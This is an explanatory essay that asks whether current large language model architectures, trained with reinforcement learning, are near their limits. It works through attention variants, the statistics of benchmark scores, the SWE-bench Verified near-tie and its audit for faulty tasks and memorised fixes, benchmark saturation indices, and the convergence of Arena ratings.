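# Are current large language model architectures near their limits, even with reinforcement learning?

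## What is a language model's architecture, and what would it mean to reach its limit?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question or a half-finished program, it produces one fragment at a time until the answer is complete. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained these models in two stages, first to predict a very large body of text and then by reinforcement learning, which here means practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Rival companies' models now often score within a point or two of each other. In the charts Alibaba published when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, the model scored 75.7 on a programming test called DeepSWE v1.1, and models from Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75.5, 75.2 and 74.2 (TecAdmin, *Qwen4-Max Released*, 2026). Some observers have concluded from scores like these that the design the models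 share is near its limit.

A language model's architecture is the fixed plan for which calculations turn input into output, and in what order. Training sets the values of the billions of numbers used in those calculations, called parameters or weights. The training data, the training method and the software around the model are separate from the architecture, so changing any of them can improve a model without changing its architecture. For example, in late 2026 the French company Mistral credited three more weeks of reinforcement learning for the gains of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 over an earlier preview, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

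### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, each vector holds 8,192 numbers, according to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

In nearly all large language models these vectors then pass through a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For the token at position i, the layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It multiplies the query with the key of every position up to and including i, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

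output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), with a(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

Both sums run over the positions up to i, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he was driving", a layer might put most of the weight for "he" on "Tom", which adds information about Tom to the vector for "he". The other part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

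The number of layers is fixed, so a hard token goes through no more of them than an easy one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passes each generated token through 40 layers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). If the model needs more steps than that to work something out, it has to continue on later tokens.

### The two stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in real text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Nvidia pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek pre-trained its larger V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4*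 (2026). The result is a base model. Its average penalty falls as computation and data increase, along curves that researchers can fit with simple formulas called scaling laws.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In one round, the model might make eight attempts at the problem "How many divisors does 360 have?" The attempts differ because software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Two attempts end in the correct answer, 24, and six end in wrong answers. A checking program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, so the average is 0.25. The training algorithm subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts a little more probable and those of the wrong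 attempts a little less. The cycle repeats over a very large number of problems. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for V4. In its original form, the algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards.

The checker in this example looks only at the final answer, so an attempt that reached 24 by a lucky mistake is reinforced as strongly as a sound one. If all eight attempts fail, the average score is 0, every difference from it is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

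In practice, training doesn't divide neatly into two stages. DeepSeek first tunes the base model on worked examples, then uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and finally trains a single model to imitate them all. Nvidia ran RLVR over a mixture of reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks and trained more than ten specialist teachers alongside. None of these steps changes the network's architecture. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports no new algorithm in this part of the training, and the substantive changes were in the data and practice tasks.

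### Chain of thought and inference compute

A model reaches the right answer to hard problems more often when it writes out intermediate steps, so RLVR tends to make it do this more. These steps are called the model's chain of thought, and a model that has learned in this way to write them before answering is called a reasoning model. Writing the steps also loosens the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on sequential computation. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so a 40-layer network that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought makes 40,000 layer passes in sequence, compared with 40 for a one-token answer.

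Inference compute, the computation needed each time somebody uses a model, grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of attempts. Users can often choose how much to use. Alibaba offers three effort settings for Qwen4-Max and caps the chain of thought at 262,144 tokens, according to TecAdmin. A test score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and the same model can score very differently at another. DeepSeek found that its smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, roughly matched the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to think for longer, but still trailed it on tests of knowledge. Extra reasoning seems to make up for smaller size when a model can work out the answer, but much less when it has to have stored the answer.

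### What "current architecture" covers in 2026

The basic architecture of language models has changed less than the pace of releases might suggest. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 are still structurally similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. But "the transformer" of 2026 is a family of designs that differ in ways that matter for any claim about limits. The best evidence on these designs comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters and often a technical report.

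One change, the mixture-of-experts layer, is now close to universal. It contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets a developer increase what a model stores without a matching rise in the computation per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, according to Kimi (2026), the company's product site. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 22 of 512. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for any one token, compared with 10 per cent for Nemotron and 5 per cent for the 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 as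 a mixture-of-experts transformer, though some of them are transformers only in a loose sense.

The definition of a current architecture is loose because developers have changed how attention works. In the original design, every token draws on every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's engineers regard this as a basic obstacle to longer reasoning, and developers have tried several ways to overcome it.

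Sparse attention uses a small, low-compute component to score the earlier positions, then selects the highest-scoring ones and runs full attention only over those. In A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, each token attends to 2,048 positions, which is 1.6 per cent of a text of 128,000 tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Compressed attention merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. DeepSeek-V4 combines compression with selection in some layers and uses heavier compression without selection in others. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the memory for stored keys and values that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

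Linear attention departs further from the original. A linear-attention layer carries a fixed-size summary of earlier positions instead of a list of them, and updates it with each token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text grows. State-space layers, the best known of which is Mamba, work on a similar principle. A fixed summary can lose detail, and the large models that use these layers keep some ordinary attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the biggest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 15 of the 60 layers that mix information between positions use full attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 of ordinary attention, and in November its successor K3.1 Pro made those 24 sparse. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests that the full-attention layers retrieve information, while the linear layers help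 build the query that determines what is retrieved.

Most of this work aims to improve efficiency. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes the benefits of linear hybrids that motivate their use as primarily computational. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts only one change in K3 that was not an efficiency measure, a new way of connecting layers that improved results a little and added about 4 per cent to the cost of training. A smaller model may depart further from the usual design. A news item on HeadTopics, *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*, repeats a description of Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so the number of steps per token no longer depends on the number of distinct layers. The item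 is a repost and gives no technical detail.

Outsiders know far less about the strongest closed models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as released in November 2026 without published weights. Alibaba gave parameter counts for Qwen4-Max but published no technical report at launch. Anyone who says the leading models' architecture has reached its limit is mostly inferring that architecture from open models made by other companies.

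### Five things that "limit" can mean

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer, distinguishes sceptical researchers who blame the structure of language models from those who blame how companies train them. People use the word "limit" for at least five situations, which call for different remedies.

The test may be unable to measure further improvement. If the answer key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96, and so does a more capable model released a year later.

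The network may be unable to compute the answer, whatever values its parameters take. For example, a network with only linear-attention layers stores what it has read in a summary of fixed size. If it has to repeat a random string of digits that contains more information than the summary can hold, at least two possible strings must leave it in the same state, and it will get at least one of them wrong however it is trained. Full attention avoids this problem because it keeps every earlier position available, but its fixed number of layers has other consequences, which theorists have studied with formal proofs.

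A third possibility is that suitable parameters exist but training does not find them. Suppose a base model would solve the divisor problem once in a million attempts. In almost every group of eight attempts, all eight would fail, so every reward would equal the group's average and RLVR would have nothing to reinforce. Architecture can contribute to this problem, since some architectures are easier to train than others. DeepSeek's engineers wanted to widen the connections between layers with a scheme called hyper-connections, but found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many layers. They fixed this by restricting the matrices that mix these connections to non-negative ones whose rows and columns each add up to one. The restriction makes training stable, though it only reduces the options available to the network.

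An architecture may also reach its limit when further gains are possible but take too much computation to be practical. For example, going from 4,000 tokens of text to a million, a factor of about 256, multiplies the comparisons in ordinary attention by roughly 65,000. DeepSeek reports that over the same range, the computation V4.1-Flash needs to generate each token rises by only a quarter.

Finally, data or computing power may run out. If the successor to a model trained on 33 trillion tokens needed 330 trillion tokens of good text, and only 99 trillion existed, nobody could train it as planned, however capable its design.

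Strictly speaking, the architecture is the limit only when no setting of the model's parameters could produce the right answer. A failure of training may also be partly due to the architecture, as the hyper-connections show. A saturated benchmark, high costs or a shortage of text can hold scores down under any architecture, though a more efficient one makes a budget go further.

### Expensive progress and a real ceiling

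High cost and a true ceiling are easy to confuse on a graph. The invented numbers below show two models' scores on a test marked out of 100 as their developers spend more on computation.

| Cost (units) | Model A | Model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 66.3 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 68.1 |

Model A gains ten points with each tenfold increase in resources. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, its scores form a straight line, which looks like healthy progress. But the first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units and the last takes 9,000. On an ordinary axis, the same scores rise steeply and then appear to flatten, although model A doesn't reach a ceiling anywhere in the table.

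Model B's score has an asymptote at 70, a level it keeps approaching but never reaches. Its distance from 70 halves with each tenfold increase in cost, from 30 to 15 to 7.5 and so on. Model B is still ahead at a cost of 100, so an analyst with a few noisy measurements at low cost could easily pick the wrong model. Model A's line cannot continue forever either, because it would reach the test's maximum score of 100 at a cost of a million units. The test could not measure any improvement beyond that.

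The asymptote of a fitted curve depends on the network and on everything else the developer held constant while measuring it, including the data and the training method. Researchers who fit such curves to reinforcement learning have to determine which of these factors sets the asymptote before they can attribute it to the network.

A more efficient architecture moves the line sideways, so the same score takes less computation. Kimi claims that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, through a new architecture and better data and training. A saving of that size would raise model A's score by four points at any given amount of computation, but the next ten points would still take ten times as much computation.

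## When two rival models get the same score, have they hit a common ceiling?

In August 2025 an article on the technology site Unite.AI, "The 75% Ceiling", suggested that current methods were near their limit. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models two days apart that almost tied on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5 per cent and GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent. The article's claim is easy to check because later models have been scored on the same test.

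Both companies published their own scores. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gave 74.5 per cent on 5 August, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave 74.9 per cent on 7 August. Soon afterwards, TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* covered a third model, a version of GPT-5 tuned for programming.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an earlier version of this argument in April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted the scores of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Scores jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but rose very little from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. He also counted five to seven models roughly level with GPT-4 and none clearly ahead of it. Because scores near the top of a test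 have little room to rise, he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. He called the evidence tentative. Developers added large-scale reinforcement learning later that year, so any slowdown he detected was under an earlier way of training.

### The argument and its premises

Two models built by separate companies have the same score. According to the 75 per cent argument, a shared limit is the best explanation when independent efforts end up in the same place, so the methods both companies use must be close to their limit.

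Matching scores would probably point to a common ceiling if both companies had stopped because they couldn't go any higher. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only the newest models their makers had on sale that week, and both companies' scores were still rising. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had scored 69.1 per cent on the same test, and Anthropic's Opus 4 had scored 72.5. Anthropic's gain was small, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1*, counted it among "very small incremental gains". But Anthropic said in its announcement that it planned "substantially larger improvements" within weeks.

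The assumption that the models are independent is also doubtful, since the companies share much of their published research, data sources and targets. GPT-5-Codex adds even less independent evidence because it is a version of GPT-5.

That leaves the premise that looks safest, that the scores agree.

### How precise is a score of 75 per cent?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable subset of an older benchmark, after human experts had screened the tasks. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a change to the code. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and others check that the patch hasn't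 broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Treat the 500 jobs as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. A model that could solve a proportion p of the pool will score somewhere near p on the sample, with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.75 and n = 500, this comes to 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a larger error, about 2.7 points, because both scores are uncertain. The gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was 0.4 points, or 2 tasks in 500. A 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from GPT-5 being about 6 points better to about 5 points worse. A test of this kind would need about 90,000 tasks to distinguish two models whose true success rates differ by 0.4 points.

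This calculation treats the two models' errors as unrelated, which overstates the uncertainty. Both models were tested on nearly the same jobs, and only the jobs that one passed and the other failed affect the comparison. If there were 75 such jobs out of the 500, the standard error of the difference would be √75/500, or 1.7 points, which is still four times the gap.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. By the simpler calculation, even two models of exactly equal ability would score within 0.4 points of each other only about one time in nine. A gap of 3 points would have been almost as compatible with equal ability.

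Anthropic and OpenAI also used slightly different sets of tasks. Anthropic used all 500, while OpenAI used 477, leaving out 23 whose reference solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been 71.5 per cent if it had failed all 23 and 76.1 per cent if it had solved them all. The true effect was probably small. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test, describes a similar exclusion of 16 tasks that shifts GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points. Still, even a small effect could reverse the 0.4-point gap between the two models.

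The settings differed as well. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and gave it a command line and a file editor. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with a short prompt instructing it to check its solutions thoroughly. The choice of harness, the software that gives a model tools and returns their results, can change a score by several points. Vals AI, an independent testing company, lists GPT-5.5 on its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) results page at 82.6 per cent in a minimal harness with only a command line and at 76.4 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. At least three scores have been published for GPT-5, and they differ by much more than the two rivals' scores did: 74.9 from OpenAI, about 72.8 in the timeline of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and 69.0 from Vals AI.

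The two models did get the same reported score, but this is almost no evidence of a common ceiling. Even if the scores had been measured perfectly, they would only show how these two models performed, not whether the next model could score higher.

### What the next models scored

The next one arrived within eight weeks. Stanford HAI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2 per cent on 29 September 2025 and GPT-5.1 at about 76.3 on 12 November. By February 2026 the best reported score was 80.9. Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in a system card dated 7 April 2026. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figures.

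Companies choose their own settings, so the scores from Vals AI, which ran all 500 tasks in one harness, are easier to compare. The last column shows the share of tasks solved among the 42 that take between one and four hours.

| Model | Released | Score (%) | 1–4 hour tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 70.0 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4 | 43 |
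| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.2 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0 | 90 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fall between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, at 82.6 and 88.6 per cent. Vals AI has no entry for Opus 4.1, so its table can't reproduce the original tie. It does show that scores rose 28 points from GPT-5 to Opus 5 in under a year, about ten times the standard error of the difference between two scores. The gains were largest on the longer tasks, where a limit on the models' ability should have appeared first. Vals AI last updated the ranking on 1 September 2026, with Opus 5 still first, and has since stopped running the test on new models.

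Outsiders can't tell whether a change of architecture helped the closed models at the top break the ceiling, but DeepSeek's models offer a hint. Vals AI lists "DeepSeek V4" at 77.4 per cent and "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813" at 96.4 per cent. If these are the same network with further training, as the names suggest, the score rose 19 points without a change of architecture.

The text of the Stanford HAI report describes performance on SWE-bench Verified as rising from about 60 per cent in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but those are percentages of a human baseline. The best raw scores in 2025 were around 80 per cent, which implies a human baseline of roughly 80 per cent, and the report still places models slightly below it. The 75 per cent ceiling had collapsed by the end of 2025, but models had passed it by about 5 points, not the nearly 25 that "close to 100%" would mean as a raw score.

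### OpenAI's audit of the test

The ceiling claim failed as a prediction about scores. It is harder to tell whether the models improved at programming as much as the scores suggest, because the test turned out to have serious faults.

In February 2026, when the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

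The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the model had no way to know. One task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails with an import error. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for work that wasn't in the description. In one of these, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

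OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 tasks it audited (59.4 per cent) were bad, but it had picked those 138 because a model struggled with them, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole test. The 82 bad tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and nobody audited the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent and now labels the test "Flawed".

A model that scores 75 per cent on the full set fails 125 tasks. Up to 82 of those failures could have come from faulty tests, which would hold back every company's model. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest attainable score would be 83.6 per cent. The article's third premise might therefore have been half right, because rival models did share a limit, but faulty tests would have caused a good part of it.

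Scores then rose past 83.6. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible. Skill may explain some of those passes, since a capable model can guess a conventional function name, or notice two neighbouring bugs and fix them too. But the other part of the audit points to a less flattering explanation.

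The tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the task description doesn't. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, and the model added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models over as many as 15 turns per task, to test how much they could reproduce from memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting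 scores.

This weakens the later gains as evidence at least as much as it weakens the case for a ceiling. A model that remembers a fix may score higher without being better at programming, because remembering the fix helps it pass tests with unstated requirements. It is unclear how many points memory adds. OpenAI showed that every model it probed recalled some tasks, but didn't estimate how much this raised their scores. Assessing its own model, Anthropic argues in the Mythos Preview system card that contamination doesn't explain the improvement. It relies on an automated auditor that estimated how likely each patch was to have been memorised.

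I doubt that memory accounts for the whole rise, partly because GPT-5 could have learned from the same material as Opus 5. OpenAI introduced the test in August 2024, using fixes that were already public. However, larger or more heavily trained models may retain more of that material, and the test can't separate better memory from greater ability. We can therefore conclude only that the methods of 2025 and 2026 were not stuck at 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. We need other tests to find out how much ability improved.

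### Saturation and stagnation

A plateau can mean that models have mastered a test, that the test has stopped distinguishing between them, or that the models are stuck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest level the test allows. It uses "stagnation" for scores that are indistinguishable but not approaching that level. Stagnation can come from a limit in the models, but also from noise, an insensitive test or faults in the test's construction.

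They measure the crowding at the top with an index. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions. Then

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

S = exp(−R²)

R measures the spread of the top five models' scores relative to the uncertainty in those scores. When the spread is small, R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent, and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the top five span 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 have a "high" or "very high" index, meaning 0.7 or more.

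The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on how this index calculates standard error. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions, whereas this one divides by the square root of n, so a test with 500 questions counts as though it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it also makes models much more likely to count as indistinguishable. Two models scoring near 75 per cent on a 500-question test would have to differ by about 25 points to be separable at the 95 per cent level. With the usual formula, every benchmark's index would be lower, and the number of benchmarks above 0.7 could only stay the same or fall. In the study's sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed under the usual formula, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 per cent of benchmarks stayed in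 the same category.

The index also does not account for the second condition. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a test can have a very high index even when the top models score far below full marks. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score about 79 per cent, which the researchers themselves interpret as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks include cases like this.

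Stagnation and saturation are very different situations, but they can produce similar index values. On SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent. Even if the fifth-best model was 5 points behind, the index would have been 0.87. This was stagnation, because the leaders were crowded together well short of 100 per cent, and short of the 83.6 per cent ceiling that the faulty tests might have imposed. On Vals AI's table of September 2026, the top five models range from 97.0 to 95.4 per cent and the index is 0.92. This is saturation, because there is hardly any room left above them.

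The 2025 scores alone could not show whether the leading models had hit a ceiling. If the best score so far is the only estimate of the ceiling, the leaders are at the ceiling by definition. Showing otherwise required either an inspection of the failed tasks or a better model. OpenAI's audit provided the inspection, and better models followed in 2026.

Even if stagnating scores reflected a real weakness in the models, they wouldn't point to the architecture as the cause. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) list the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation can resolve after "architectural breakthroughs". The full paper more cautiously allows for advances in architecture, training or evaluation. Its examples are models built around reasoning and models equipped with tools, which mainly involve changes in training and in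 the surrounding software.

The near-tie between four companies' models on DeepSWE v1.1 in November 2026 closely resembles the one on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. To use it as evidence of a ceiling, researchers would have to check the tasks that all four models fail, then show that several later generations with more training also fail them.

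## Why do models from different companies end up so close together?

The top models from rival companies have moved closer together on Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Stanford HAI, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 points in March 2026, a spread of 22 points. In the institute's report from the year before, the top four models spanned about 97 points.

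Arena points work like chess ratings, in that only the difference between two scores matters. If one model has D more points than another, its expected share of the votes between them, counting a tie as half a vote each, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 97-point lead would win about 64 votes in 100, and one with a 22-point lead would win about 53. Stanford HAI also gives some gaps as percentages, such as a 2.7 per cent lead for the best American model over the best Chinese one. These percentages mean very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink them without changing any votes.

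The leading score rose over the same period, from 1,405 points for OpenAI's o1, the top American model in February 2025, to 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 thirteen months later. If Arena's scale held steady, voters would prefer the newer model about 64% of the time, the same advantage that first place had over fourth in the earlier report.

Models can be close together at any level of performance. Two models with 1,000 and 1,020 points are as close as two with 1,500 and 1,520. A narrowing gap shows that the followers have gained on the leader, but only the leader's own scores can show whether it has stopped improving.

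Arena is an imperfect measure of that level. Singh and colleagues argue in a 2025 analysis, summarised by Stanford HAI, that companies can test or swap model variants outside the public record. If a company privately enters ten equally good variants and each score has a random error of about 8 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average, which is more than half the gap between first and fourth place. Singh and colleagues also found that training on extra Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. If all the leading companies do this, their scores could rise and bunch together without an equal gain in ability. Such training can't easily explain the whole rise, though, because the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which doesn't use votes, went up by 30 percentage points in a year.

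### What could bring rivals together

The leader's score on Arena rose by 98 points while the gap closed. If a shared architecture were holding every model back, the leader would have stopped improving while the others caught up, so any ceiling must be higher than the scores of March 2026. Meta also builds transformers, but its best model had only 1,335 points at the time. Stanford HAI links Meta's flat score to a slowdown in its releases.

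Companies that train similar networks on much the same public text, with comparable chips and budgets, might also get similar results even if they learned nothing from each other. Their scores would then rise together, and a company that cut its investment would fall behind.

Companies do learn from each other, though. Researchers publish methods and change employers, and a developer can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model. If copying keeps the models close, a company with a new technique should pull ahead for a while and then lose its lead as others adopt the technique. Models trained on a rival model's outputs should also pick up some of its mistakes.

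Companies may also be aiming at the same benchmarks. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that each company tended to drop a benchmark once its models did well on it. Models from at least one of the companies had reached 80 per cent on 27 of the benchmarks. The other 25 included 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024. By these counts, ten benchmarks from before 2025 remained unbeaten, though Deveci and Ataman describe nearly all the benchmarks from that period as beaten.

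If models score close together because companies target popular tests, their scores should be further apart on unfamiliar ones. Deveci and Ataman could not check this properly because the companies reported results on too few of the same tests. They found that scores often fell when a harder test arrived, which could mean that companies had tuned their models to the old test or just that the new one was harder.

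### Lead changes and the open-weight lag

At least three companies had the top American model on Arena in just over a year. OpenAI's o1 was ahead in February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first place after its release in March, and Anthropic led in March 2026. American and Chinese models also traded places at the top several times. Some of these changes may be noise, since an 8-point gap means votes split about 51 to 49. But noise is unlikely to explain a 98-point rise in the leading score.

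Open-weight models show more clearly how quickly others catch up. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, and by August 2024 the lead had shrunk to 7. The lead grew again as new closed models came out, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with open weights in January 2025, and in February it trailed o1 by 5 points.

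By March 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5, was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. If the leading score had risen steadily since February 2025, GLM-5 was about six months behind the leader.

Copying would explain why a gap opens with a new technique and mostly closes within months. But DeepSeek's researchers may have been working on the same idea already, and a steady lag could also come from a smaller budget. These figures fit copying and similar resources about equally well, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling because the leaders kept improving.

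### Do models with equal scores make the same mistakes?

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66 per cent of the questions, and the top models, which all scored above 60 per cent, disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent. Yang and Wang conclude that the models have distinct patterns of error.

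However, they don't calculate how much the models would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such models that each score 70 per cent on questions with ten options would both be right on 49 per cent and pick the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so they would disagree on the remaining 50 per cent. If each scored 80 per cent, they would disagree on about 36 per cent. The top models therefore probably disagreed less than models with unrelated mistakes would have.

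Models can disagree often and still share most of their failures. Suppose the two models that score 70 per cent disagree on 25 per cent of the questions. Because their scores are equal, each can be right where the other is wrong on at most 12.5 per cent of the questions. Each model fails 30 per cent, so both must fail on at least 17.5 per cent, almost twice the 9 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

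Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of similarity that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. In the example above, κ is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, κ tended to be higher for more accurate models, even though the researchers compared each model only with those from other developers.

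*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Here too, more accurate models had more errors in common. But exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so we should expect some agreement above chance from any test-takers, human or machine.

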